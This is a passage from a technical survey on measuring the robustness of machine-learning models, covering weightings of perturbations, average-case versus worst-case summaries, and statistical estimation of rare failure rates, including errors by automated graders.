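On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 94.0% on the original wording to 89.2% on average across wordings, but its results differed between wordings for 16.4% of the questions. Rewrites that changed the question could explain part of this. If 4% of rewrites did so and each question had five, about 18% of questions would have at least one such rewrite. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges did not change their conclusions.

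They also expect real users to see at least as much instability, because real wording varies more than their rewrites. This is plausible but not certain, since their filter removed near-copies of the original. Real users may often type such near-copies, and models probably vary less on them.

Automatic checks that a reworded text keeps its meaning are less trustworthy when a program has searched for wordings that make a model fail. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), people judged that only 11% of such texts kept their meaning, far fewer than automatic scores had suggested. One alteration changed "professional athlete" to "professional maid". *SPARTA* (2025) reports that an automatic paraphrase detector made most of its mistakes on the pairs it gave its highest score.

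Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people whether film and service reviews were positive or negative. Nine programs had altered some of the reviews by replacing words. People gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original's, but they also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points. The error rate on altered reviews ranged from 12.5% for the best program to 45% for each of the two worst.

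Human reviewers need precise instructions too. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) told its reviewers to reject any rewrite that flipped a negation, changed a number or name, reversed a comparison, or swapped a subject and object. Such edits may alter only one word, so a measure of overall similarity can miss them.

### Weights from expected use

Reliability engineers take their weights from an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive in use. With these weights, the failure probability is the share of inputs on which the system fails over a long run of ordinary operation.

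Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks. They divide the input space into cells small enough that each should have only one correct label. For each cell i, they estimate the failure rate λᵢ by random testing, and the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in that cell from the density of collected data. The overall failure probability is then

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

For example, if three cells contain 90%, 9% and 1% of inputs, and the model's failure rates in them are 0.1%, 1% and 20%, its overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.38%. Equal weights would give 7.0%.

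In their experiments on an artificial dataset of points in a square, using the profile instead of equal weights raised the failure rate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because inputs were most common near the boundary between labels, where the network made its mistakes. For handwritten digits, the profile lowered the rate from 10.7% to 3.7%. Because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a second network first compressed each digit image to eight numbers, and the digit result covers only the 170,000 most heavily used cells.

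It is safe to assume that an untested cell always fails, but this can make the bound on the overall failure rate much higher. If the tested cells cover 99% of use and fail 0.1% of the time, the bound is 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the untested 1%.

The profile may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues assumed that their dataset was a random sample of future use, but acknowledge that this is often false because developers collect similar numbers of examples of every label so that a model learns the rare ones. Recorded inputs from real use would be better, and they need no labels. A profile also doesn't measure the harm an error would cause. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), which develops the method further, distinguishes dangerous errors, such as reading a red traffic light as green, from those that only reduce performance.

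### Uniform weights in many dimensions

A uniform weighting requires no information about use and looks neutral. In a space of many dimensions, though, it puts almost all its weight on the largest changes. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the share of the volume within 90% of the radius is 0.9^d. For a flat disc, this is 81%. For a digit image with 784 pixels, it is

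0.9^784 ≈ 10⁻³⁶.

Half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.09% of the radius, so uniform sampling almost never tests much smaller changes, even with a very large number of samples.

The same calculation applies to every norm, but the result means something different for each. In an L∞ ball, a random change almost always moves at least one pixel nearly as far as the limit allows, while the average pixel moves half that far. Normally distributed noise does not solve the problem because, as *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, its L2 size concentrates around σ√d, where σ is the standard deviation for each pixel and d is the number of pixels. With σ = 0.1 and 784 pixels, nearly every sample has an L2 size close to 2.8.

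A tester who wants to include small changes can pick the size first and then a random direction. For example, if a network fails on every change larger than 95% of the radius and on no others, its failure probability is almost exactly 100% under uniform weighting by volume, but 5% when all sizes are equally likely.

Uniform weights also make dangerous directions look rare. Suppose a flat boundary separates the failures from the rest of an L2 ball with radius ε. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that if a share ρ of the ball lies beyond the boundary, its distance from the centre is approximately

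ε z / √d,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability ρ. If one change in a million causes failure, z is 4.75, and in 784 dimensions the boundary is only 17% of the way to the edge of the ball. An opponent could reach it with a change about a sixth of the permitted size.

### The same changes on another scale

As with blur, the probability of failure under rotation depends on the scale used to measure the perturbation. A classifier of aerial photographs, whose labels stay the same under any rotation, might fail when the angle exceeds 120 degrees out of a possible 180. If all angles are equally likely, it fails 33% of the time. A tester could instead measure rotation by the straight-line distance a corner of the photograph moves, which is proportional to the sine of half the angle. If all these distances are equally likely, the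 same classifier fails 1 − sin 60° = 13% of the time. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, the two scales give almost identical results because the distance is nearly proportional to the angle.

An operational profile avoids the problem. If records show that 2% of photographs are rotated by more than 120 degrees, that share is the same on either scale.

Without such records, a tester can at least choose the tests and the weights separately. Shen and colleagues chose noise settings uniformly, which produced few lightly damaged images for some kinds of noise. They then fitted a curve of accuracy against visual damage and averaged it, weighting every level of damage equally. A tester could apply different weights to the same curve, for instance giving heavy snow more weight for a model to be used in the Arctic.

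### Deliberately wide distributions

If future use is uncertain, a tester may choose a distribution wider than the expected one so that unusual conditions get enough tests. The resulting failure rate describes the wide distribution, but it can limit the rate in real use. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives the bound

P_D(A) ≤ C V_B P_u(A) + ε_B.

Here A is the failure event, P_D is its probability in real use, and P_u is its probability under uniform weights on a box B of volume V_B. C is the maximum probability density of real perturbations in the box, and ε_B is the probability that a real perturbation falls outside it. For a single noise setting, suppose the density in real use is never more than three times the uniform density, and 0.1% of real perturbations fall outside the box. If the failure rate measured under uniform weights is 0.2%, the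 failure rate in use is at most 3 × 0.2% + 0.1% = 0.7%.

The guarantee becomes worthless when there are many settings. If 784 pixels vary independently and each pixel's density can be up to twice the uniform density, the multiplier is 2^784, or about 10²³⁶. Wide distributions are therefore most useful for parametrised changes with few settings.

### Random pairs of nearby inputs

Most definitions of robustness begin with one input and alter it. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead draw two inputs, x and x′, from the distribution D of real inputs, and consider only pairs no further apart than δ. A network f is probabilistically robust in their sense if

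Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The output f(x) is a list of numbers, such as the probability of each label. The constant k limits how quickly the output may change, and ε here is the tolerated share of violations. With k = 2, two inputs that are 0.1 apart may have outputs up to 0.2 apart.

If the starting point is fixed, somebody has to choose it, and the result does not extend to other inputs. The ball around it may also consist mostly of images that no camera would produce. Requiring every input to pass is too strict, because a classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary with similar inputs on either side. In Mangal and colleagues' definition, D determines which inputs count, both members of a pair are realistic, and a few violations are allowed.

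The definition doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a classifier that answers "dog" to everything satisfies it perfectly. It also gives rare inputs very little weight, because a rare input seldom has another real input nearby. Suppose 90% of inputs are spread evenly over one interval and 10% over another of the same length, far away. Close pairs from the two intervals then occur in the ratio 0.9² to 0.1², so the rarer group supplies only 1.2% of them. A network that failed on half of the close pairs in that group and on no others would have a failure rate of 0.6%. If a tester instead drew inputs from D and altered each one, and half of the alterations in the rarer group caused failure, again with no failures elsewhere, the rate would be 5%.

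Mangal and colleagues expect that the distribution D will usually be unknown and suggest using a standard distribution instead, so the weights must still be chosen. They describe an algorithm for checking the property but report no experiments with it.

### Signs of a bad choice

If people label a random sample of perturbed inputs much less accurately than the originals, the perturbation class probably includes changes that alter the correct answer or leave the input without one. The comparison with the originals is necessary because people mislabel some of those too.

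A histogram of the perturbation sizes actually tested will show whether they bunch together. Shen and colleagues divided their damage scale into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if it held at least 20 images. A uniform sample from a 784-dimensional ball would cover only the last of 40 equal parts of the radius.

Recalculating the result with another reasonable weighting takes little extra testing. If the ranking of two models reverses, or a model that passed now fails, the conclusion depends on the weights, which then need support from evidence about real use. Identifying the inputs that contribute most to the failure rate also helps. In the example with three cells, the cell that receives 1% of inputs supplies more than half of the failures. If its true share were 2%, with the extra 1% taken from the most common cell, the overall rate would rise from 0.38% to 0.58%, so a small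 error in the profile would change the result substantially.

Reports of failures in real use are the most direct evidence of which perturbations belong in the class. If a delivery robot passes every test for blur and noise but its operators keep reporting mistakes at dusk, the class should include changes in lighting.

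## Choosing a summary: average case, worst case and measures between

Once a tester has fixed the failure event, the perturbation class and the weighting, every input has its own failure probability. A test set of 10,000 images yields 10,000 probabilities. Most reports reduce these to one or two numbers, and the choice of summary can change the result more than tenfold.

In a set of 100 images, for example, 90 might never fail, 8 might each fail on 1 in 10,000 perturbations, and 2 might each fail on 30%. The average-case error would then be about 0.6% and the worst-case error 10%, and 2% of the images would fail on more than 1% of their perturbations.

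### The formulas and their order

Let rᵢ be the per-input failure probability of image i, and N the number of images. The average-case error is the mean of these probabilities:

(1/N) Σ rᵢ = (8 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.6008%.

The worst-case error is the share of images that fail under at least one perturbation. An image that fails once in 10,000 perturbations counts as much as one that fails 30% of the time, and the weighting of the perturbations has no effect.

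Robey and colleagues measure the share of images for which rᵢ exceeds a tolerance ρ. In the example, this share is 10% at ρ = 0.001%, 2% at ρ = 1% and zero at ρ = 50%. It can't exceed the worst-case error, but it can be higher or lower than the average. At ρ = 0, it differs from the worst-case error only in leaving out images whose failure-causing perturbations have a total probability of zero.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, averages the worst share ρ of outcomes. With ρ = 1%, an image that fails on 30% of perturbations scores 100%, because every perturbation in its worst 1% is a failure. An image that fails on 1 in 10,000 scores 1%, because failures make up a hundredth of its worst 1%. An image that fails on a share rᵢ of perturbations scores the smaller of rᵢ/ρ and 1, and the mean score over the 100 images is 2.08%. This mean is never lower than the average-case error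 or the share of images whose failure rate exceeds ρ, and never higher than the worst-case error.

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a family of measures with an adjustable exponent q. For one image, the measure is

(E[ℓ^q])^(1/q),

where ℓ is the network's loss on a perturbed copy and E is the mean over perturbations. If ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this equals rᵢ^(1/q). At q = 1 it is the failure probability itself. As q grows, it approaches 1 for every image that has any chance of failing, so the mean over images approaches the worst-case error.

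| Measure | Result for the 100 images |
|---|---|
| Average-case error (q = 1) | 0.60% |
| Rice and colleagues' measure, q = 2 | 1.2% |
| Share of images above a 1% tolerance | 2.0% |
| Tail average over the worst 1% | 2.08% |
| Rice and colleagues' measure, q = 10 | 5.0% |
| Rice and colleagues' measure, q = 100 | 9.3% |
| Worst-case error | 10% |

Robey and colleagues object that q is hard to choose or interpret because it has no clear relationship to any robustness property. The example supports them, since an image that fails on 1 in 10,000 perturbations scores 40% at q = 10, and this 40% is not a share of anything. A tolerance of 1% is easier to interpret.

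### Losses instead of failures

Researchers often apply these measures to the loss a network is trained to reduce, rather than to failures. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. It distinguishes a narrow mistake from a confident one.

Rice and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories. The first was trained normally, the second on randomly perturbed images, and the third adversarially, meaning on perturbations chosen to raise its loss. At q = 1, the adversarially trained network had the highest loss, at 0.73, compared with 0.45 for normal training and 0.41 for random perturbations. At q = 100 it had the lowest, at 0.74, compared with 2.72 for normal training and 1.49 for random perturbations. It would therefore rank last in a report that gave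 only the average and first in one that gave only the worst case.

The measure is also hard to estimate when q is large, because a few perturbations with very high losses dominate the mean and random sampling seldom finds them. For the ordinary network at q = 100, random sampling gave an estimate of 1.15 instead of 2.72.

An average loss puts an upper limit on the failure probability, and Zhang and colleagues use such a bound to design a training method. If a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one, the correct label has a probability of at most 50%, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. A network whose average loss over the perturbations of an image is 0.05 can therefore fail on at most 0.05/0.69 = 7.2% of them. The true rate may be far lower, because small losses on correct answers also add to the average.

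### The distance to the nearest failure

We can also describe an image by the size of the smallest change that makes the network fail on it. If changes are limited to size ε, the worst-case error is the share of images for which this size is at most ε. A list of these sizes, one per image, therefore gives the worst-case error for every ε.

Reports often reduce the list of per-image distances to its mean or minimum. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that removing a single image can change the minimum, and that the mean depends on how many easy and hard images the test set contains. It also argues that a short distance isn't always a defect, because a hard image may really be close to the boundary between two classes.

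The mean distance to the nearest failure can also hide large differences between networks. Suppose every image is 0.5 from its nearest failure for one network, while for another, half the images are at 0.1 and half at 0.9. The mean is 0.5 for both, but with perturbations limited to a size of 0.2, the worst-case error is zero for the first network and 50% for the second.

### Why the average and the worst case can lie far apart

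The gap is easiest to calculate when the boundary between success and failure is flat. Let the boundary be at distance d from an image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every number in the image. The failure probability is

Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is less than t. The formula does not contain the number of dimensions. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part has standard deviation s however many other directions there are.

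The typical length of the noise, s√n, grows with the number of dimensions, n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. If s = 0.1 and the distance to the boundary is d = 0.3, the noise is typically 5.5 long but causes failure only Φ(−3) = 0.13% of the time. A change just over 0.3 long that points straight at the boundary always causes failure, although it is about 18 times shorter. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically be only 0.17 long, less than the distance to the boundary.

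The formula also gives the distance to a flat boundary from the failure probability. If noise with s = 0.1 makes an image fail 1 time in 10,000, the boundary is 0.37 away. If the same noise makes another image fail 30% of the time, the boundary is 0.05 away. The failure probabilities differ by a factor of 3,000 but the distances by only a factor of seven, so comparing failure probabilities under random noise can exaggerate how much harder one image is to attack than another.

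Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so the worst case over all such noise is meaningless, as Rice and colleagues note. A tester who uses Gaussian noise for the average case has to set a separate limit on the size of the noise for the worst case.

### How well the link holds for real networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested whether real networks behave as if their boundaries were flat. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed and used that level to predict the distance to the nearest failure. They then searched for that failure with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that raises the loss.

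For most images, across several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the nearest failure found by search was about as far away as the error rate in noise predicted. Ford and colleagues concluded that failures under small chosen changes are no closer than that error rate implies, so a strangely shaped decision boundary is not needed to explain them. But a search gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure. For one photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to a particular wrong label was 0.25, and a search for that label found it at 0.19. A search that accepted any wrong label found a failure at 0.024.

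They also applied a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If noise of scale s causes failure with probability r < 1/2, then at least half of the *noisy* copies are within −sΦ⁻¹(r) of a failure. For r = 0.13% and s = 0.1, this distance is 0.3. The theorem does not bound the distance from the original image to a failure, so the claim about clean photographs depends on the experiments.

If errors in noise and errors under adversarial changes are linked, training against one kind should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced errors in noise, and that training with noise gave moderate protection against adversarial changes. A well-known adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was an exception, because it resisted small adversarial changes but did no better in noise. Both kinds of training also made networks worse at handling fog and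 low contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, while the ordinary one was about 85% accurate.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) later found more differences between ordinary test errors and adversarial errors, using an artificial visual task with a known class boundary. With almost unlimited training data, ordinary test errors were mostly near that boundary, on images that people also find difficult, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the adversarial search to images that the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors.

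*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) also finds that the number of dimensions matters, but adds that typical images must lie some distance from the decision boundary; otherwise, random noise would cause failures often enough to reveal the vulnerability. It also gives a less favourable account of training with noise, which in high dimensions reduced accuracy by more than the slight gain in protection seemed to justify.

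*PRBench* confirms that adversarial training also protects against random noise, but training on noise gives little protection against attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained with small uniform noise classified only 0.05% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 49% for an adversarially trained network. A high failure rate under noise is therefore good evidence that there are failures close to the original input, but a low rate is only weak evidence that there are none.

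### Training for a tolerance

Robey and colleagues wanted networks that would withstand nearly all perturbations without losing as much accuracy as they usually do under adversarial training. Their method trains on the tail average. For each image, it draws random perturbations, estimates the loss that only the worst share ρ of them exceeds, and adjusts the network to reduce losses above that level. They drew perturbations uniformly from a ball in which no pixel changes by more than 8/255, and compared the method with nine others on CIFAR-10.

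| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random perturbations | Images failing on at most 1% | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Tail average | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The best of the nine alternatives reached 82.9% at the 1% tolerance, so the gain was 5.7 percentage points. The gain was smaller on two easier digit datasets, at 1.8 points for photographed house numbers and 0.2 for handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 network had learned to make failures rare, but an attack can still find rare failures, and under attack the network did slightly worse than one with ordinary training.

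Robey and colleagues also explain why tolerating a small share of failures can require giving up much less accuracy than tolerating none. They analyse an idealised problem with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points. If the classifier may fail on any positive share of perturbations, however small, the accuracy it has to give up shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows, whereas the loss does not shrink if it may never fail. This follows from the same geometry as the flat-boundary example, in which random noise hardly moves an image towards the boundary.

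*PRBench* disputes the comparison with adversarial training, arguing that robustness scores should cover only images the network classifies correctly before perturbation, because a network that sticks to a wrong answer isn't robust. By that measure, adversarial training beats training on the tail average. But Robey and colleagues compare each answer with the true label, so an image the network always gets wrong already counts as a failure. Leaving such images out raises the scores of less accurate networks.

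Multiplying *PRBench*'s scores by clean accuracy converts them to shares of all images. The result is approximate because a network may misclassify a clean image but classify most of its perturbed copies correctly. The scores below are for CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 1% and perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on correctly read images | Approximate share of all images |
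|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Tail average | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training moves from first place to last, but it does better when the noise is larger. With perturbations of up to 0.08, average accuracy over all images, calculated in the same way, is 85.6% for the noise-trained network and 82.1% for the adversarially trained one. With perturbations of up to 0.1, the figures are 77.5% and 81.0%. *PRBench*'s conclusion that adversarial training brings robustness to random perturbations "for free" is therefore true for images the network already gets right, but for the whole test set it depends on the size of the noise.

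### Averages relative to another network

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed a summary for their catalogue of corruptions, which they call ImageNet-C. For each corruption c, they add up a network's error rates over the five levels of severity and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE_c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error is the mean of the 15 ratios. The 77% given earlier for ResNet-50 is this mean, not an error rate. The network's ratios ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur.

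Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others, but it also changes how much each corruption counts in the average. If AlexNet fails on 80% of foggy images and 40% of bright ones, reducing a network's error rate by 12 percentage points lowers its ratio to AlexNet's by 15 points for fog and 30 for brightness. Two networks with the same average error can therefore have different mean corruption errors, and the one that does better on the corruptions where AlexNet makes fewer errors will have the lower score.

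A second version of the ratio subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. For example, if AlexNet's error rises from 44% to 80% and a newer network's from 24% to 62%, the plain ratio is 78% but the relative ratio is 38/36 = 106%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, yet corruption increases its error by more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in the relative ratio between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets. The plain ratio is more useful for choosing a network that makes few mistakes on corrupted images, and the relative ratio for measuring how much corruption increases error.

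Both versions are average-case measures that weight every severity level equally. They also depend on small details of how the images are stored. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained network on the most severe Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise themselves, but 10% accurate on the published files, which JPEG compression had altered slightly.

### Robustness curves

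A summary at one noise level doesn't show what happens at others. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, plot error against the standard deviation of the noise, σ, which they scale to the spread of each input feature. Their measure of error is the smallest θ for which

P(MSE ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α,

where MSE is the mean squared error over the whole test set after adding noise, and α is 0.05. They divide θ by the network's error without noise, so a value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

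This is a quantile, like Robey and colleagues' measure, but Levene and Harris average over inputs first and take the quantile over noise afterwards. As a result, a larger test set gives a lower limit for the same network, and the limit does little to identify which inputs are vulnerable. If each of the 100 images in the earlier example receives one random perturbation per round, there is at most one failure in about 91% of rounds and at most two in nearly all, so the 95% limit is 2%. With 10,000 images in the same proportions, random variation mostly cancels and the limit falls to about 0.7%, close to the average.

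Levene and Harris fitted S-shaped Gompertz curves to results from five datasets, using a different network for each. When they added noise to every pixel of handwritten digits, the error doubled at σ = 0.15. The curve's "knee", after which error rises much faster, was at σ = 0.19, where the error was already 2.8 times the original. For a network that predicted cancer death rates from the calendar year, the error doubled at σ = 0.05 and was almost 18 times the original at the knee.

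They also rank the five curves with an index that rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1. The cancer network comes first and the digit network last, although the cancer network's error doubles at about a third of the noise needed to double the digit network's. A network for diagnosing heart disease, whose error never quite doubles even at σ = 1, comes fourth. Rescaling removes the amount by which error grows and keeps only the shape of the curve, so the index shouldn't be used to decide which network noise harms least; the unscaled curves are a better guide.

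### Choosing between the measures

The main argument for the worst case is that an opponent can search for failures instead of choosing at random. An opponent who can search each image's perturbations succeeds on 10% of the 100 images, compared with 0.6% under random choice. One who can also choose the image succeeds every time. Even without a search method, a low failure probability offers little protection against an opponent who can easily make many random attempts. On an image that fails once in 10,000 times, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 50,000 have a chance of more than 99%.

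Most use is not hostile, however, and the average-case error then gives the expected number of failures. Over a million uses spread evenly across the 100 images, the network would fail about 6,008 times, and the eight rarely failing images would account for only eight of those failures. Repairing these eight would cut the worst-case error from 10% to 2% but prevent almost no failures in ordinary use. An engineer trying to reduce ordinary failures could therefore waste most of the effort by using the worst-case error as a guide. Repairing the other two images would prevent nearly all the failures, though the worst-case error would still be 8%.

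Worst-case results also depend on the perturbation class. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2007) made this point about control systems, such as those that keep a machine stable when its parts differ from their specifications. A worst-case design protects only against the variations its designer allowed for, and people tend to overlook the risk from any others. The paper compares two controllers, A and B. A tolerates larger variations before any failure is possible, but the curves of failure probability against variation size suggest that B may be more robust. An engineer who expects variations beyond both limits might reasonably choose B.

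Rice and colleagues argue that people probably want a measure between the average and the worst case, because averages can miss small regions of high loss that still matter, and worst-case measures can exaggerate failures that almost never happen. An average can conceal, for instance, a group of users for whom the system hardly works. In the example, the average failure rate is 0.6%, but two images fail 30% of the time. A 1% tolerance picks out exactly those two.

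Someone has to choose the tolerance, though, and the count of passing images can change abruptly around it. With a 1% tolerance, an image that fails on 0.9% of perturbations passes and one that fails on 1.1% does not. The tail average changes more gradually, and is 90% for the first image and 100% for the second. Neither measure ensures robustness to an attacker, as the 0.7% accuracy of Robey and colleagues' network under attack shows.

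If there is room, it is better to report the distribution of per-input failure probabilities. This can take one short sentence, such as "90 images never fail, 8 fail on 1 in 10,000 perturbations, and 2 fail on 30%", from which a reader can calculate every percentage in the first table. In practice, the worst-case error requires a search for failures or a proof that there are none, and the other entries need confidence intervals.

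### Severity

None of these measures accounts for how much harm a failure does. Suppose the two images that often fail show cats, which the network mistakes for dogs, and the eight that rarely fail show red traffic lights, which it mistakes for green ones. Every number in the first table would be the same if the two images showed traffic lights and the eight showed cats.

Weighting each failure by its harm can change which failures matter most. If calling a cat a dog causes 1 unit of harm and reading a red light as green causes 10,000, the expected harm per use is 0.02 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.006 from the cats and 0.08 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 0.08 from the traffic lights. The traffic lights account for about one failure in 750 but 93% of the expected harm.

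The formulas for the average, the tail average and Rice and colleagues' family of measures would all work with a measure of harm in place of the loss. Finance already uses conditional value at risk in this way, to average the largest losses of money. But someone has to specify how harmful each error is, and the usual training losses are poor substitutes. Cross-entropy is high when a network is confidently wrong, whether it has misclassified a cat or a traffic light. The squared error that Levene and Harris use for numerical predictions counts large errors more than small ones, but it treats an overestimate of a cancer death rate the same as an equally large underestimate, whichever would do more harm.

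## Estimating a failure rate from random tests

In the examples so far, each failure probability was given, but in practice a tester has to estimate it. If failures are common enough to appear in ordinary testing, the tester can draw inputs and perturbations at random from the chosen weighting, run the model on each, count the failures, and report the observed rate with a confidence interval. Rarer failures need the methods in the next section.

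### Counting failures

If each of n independent tests fails with probability p, the chance of exactly k failures is

n! / (k! (n − k)!) · p^k (1 − p)^(n−k).

This binomial formula gives an exact confidence interval, called the Clopper-Pearson interval. For example, if 12 of 1,000 tests fail, the observed rate is 1.2% and the 95% interval runs from 0.62% to 2.09%. The lower end is the value of p at which 12 or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which 12 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

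A common shortcut for the 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the failure rate observed in n tests. This works badly when failures are few. For one failure in 20 tests, it gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, while the exact one runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. For no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, even though 20 successes don't prove that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the shortcut for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and one benchmark it examines has only 20.

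The relative precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures rather than the number of tests. With k failures, the standard error as a fraction of the rate is about 1/√k, so 100 failures give a standard error of about 10% of the rate. Collecting 100 failures takes about 10,000 tests if the model fails 1% of the time, but 10 million if it fails once in 100,000 tests.

### The rule of three

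Tests without a single failure still give an upper limit. A model with failure probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the 95% upper limit is approximately

p = 3/n.

To support a claim of a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

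A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 tests. But a tester who plans 300,000 tests and decides to continue to 474,000 only after seeing one failure gives the model a second chance to pass. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Many perturbations of few inputs

The binomial formula assumes that tests are independent. Perturbations of the same input are usually not, because some inputs are much easier to get wrong than others. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two tests on the same input. It equals the variance of the per-input failure probabilities divided by r(1 − r), where r is their mean. If a tester applies m perturbations to each input, n tests are worth only

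n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 inputs, 1,000 perturbations each and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 300.7, so 100,000 tests are worth about 330.

This correlation is realistic. The previous section's example, in which 2% of images failed often and the rest almost never, gives ρ = 0.30. If a tester draws 100 images from a large collection with these proportions, there is a 13% chance that none of them is an often-failing image. In that case, 100,000 tests on them would produce about one failure on average, compared with about 600 at the collection's true failure rate of 0.6%. The standard error of the estimated rate is 0.42 percentage points, whereas the binomial formula gives 0.02.

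A simple way to allow for clustering is to calculate a failure rate for each input, then estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of these rates by the square root of the number of inputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies economists' work on clustering to language-model tests. If no input fails, the tester can apply the rule of three to the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, this gives an upper limit of 3%, however many perturbations each one received. Clustering matters less if the claim covers only the 100 images tested, because the choice of images then adds no uncertainty.

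### Dividing the budget between inputs and perturbations

If new inputs cost nothing, the best plan for estimating the average failure rate is to use each input once. But inputs often cost more than tests, because somebody has to collect and label them. If a new input costs c times as much as a test, the best number of perturbations per input is approximately

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

For c = 100 and ρ = 0.3, this is about 15. The table compares three plans that use about as many resources as 110,000 tests.

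| Inputs | Perturbations of each | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 956 | 15 | 2,758 |
| 1,089 | 1 | 1,089 |

The middle plan gives about eight times as much information as the first. A small pilot study can supply a rough value of ρ. But 15 perturbations give little information about any single image. A tester needs about 300 perturbations of one image without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than 1% of that image's perturbations.

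### Errors by the grader

Estimating a failure rate requires deciding whether each output is a failure. For a digit classifier, this only means comparing the predicted label with the correct one, but for a language model the grader is often a person or another language model, and either can be wrong.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 good output in 1,000. A million outputs would then include about 100 real failures and 1,000 false alarms. If the grader catches every real failure, the measured rate is about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. Running more tests narrows the confidence interval around 0.11% but does not correct this error.

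If the grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good outputs, the true rate is

p = (q − f) / (s − f),

where q is the share of all outputs flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's error rates from a separate set of outputs that people have also graded. For rare failures, this set would have to be enormous. If people check 10,000 good outputs, the standard error of f is about 0.03%, three times the failure rate the tester wants to measure. Reducing it to a tenth of that failure rate would take about ten million checks.

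Having people check every flagged output usually takes less work, and in this example it means 1,100 checks. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses 20 of the 100 failures, those 20 are among the almost 999,000 outputs that it passed.

A grader's bias can also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against applying one correction to several models without justifying it, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

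### PRoA: testing until the answer is clear

A tester who only wants to know whether an image's failure probability is below a tolerance can often stop early, provided the interval allows for this. PRoA, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed for changes such as rotation and blur, draws perturbations of one image in batches. After n perturbations, it puts a margin of

h = √( (0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n )

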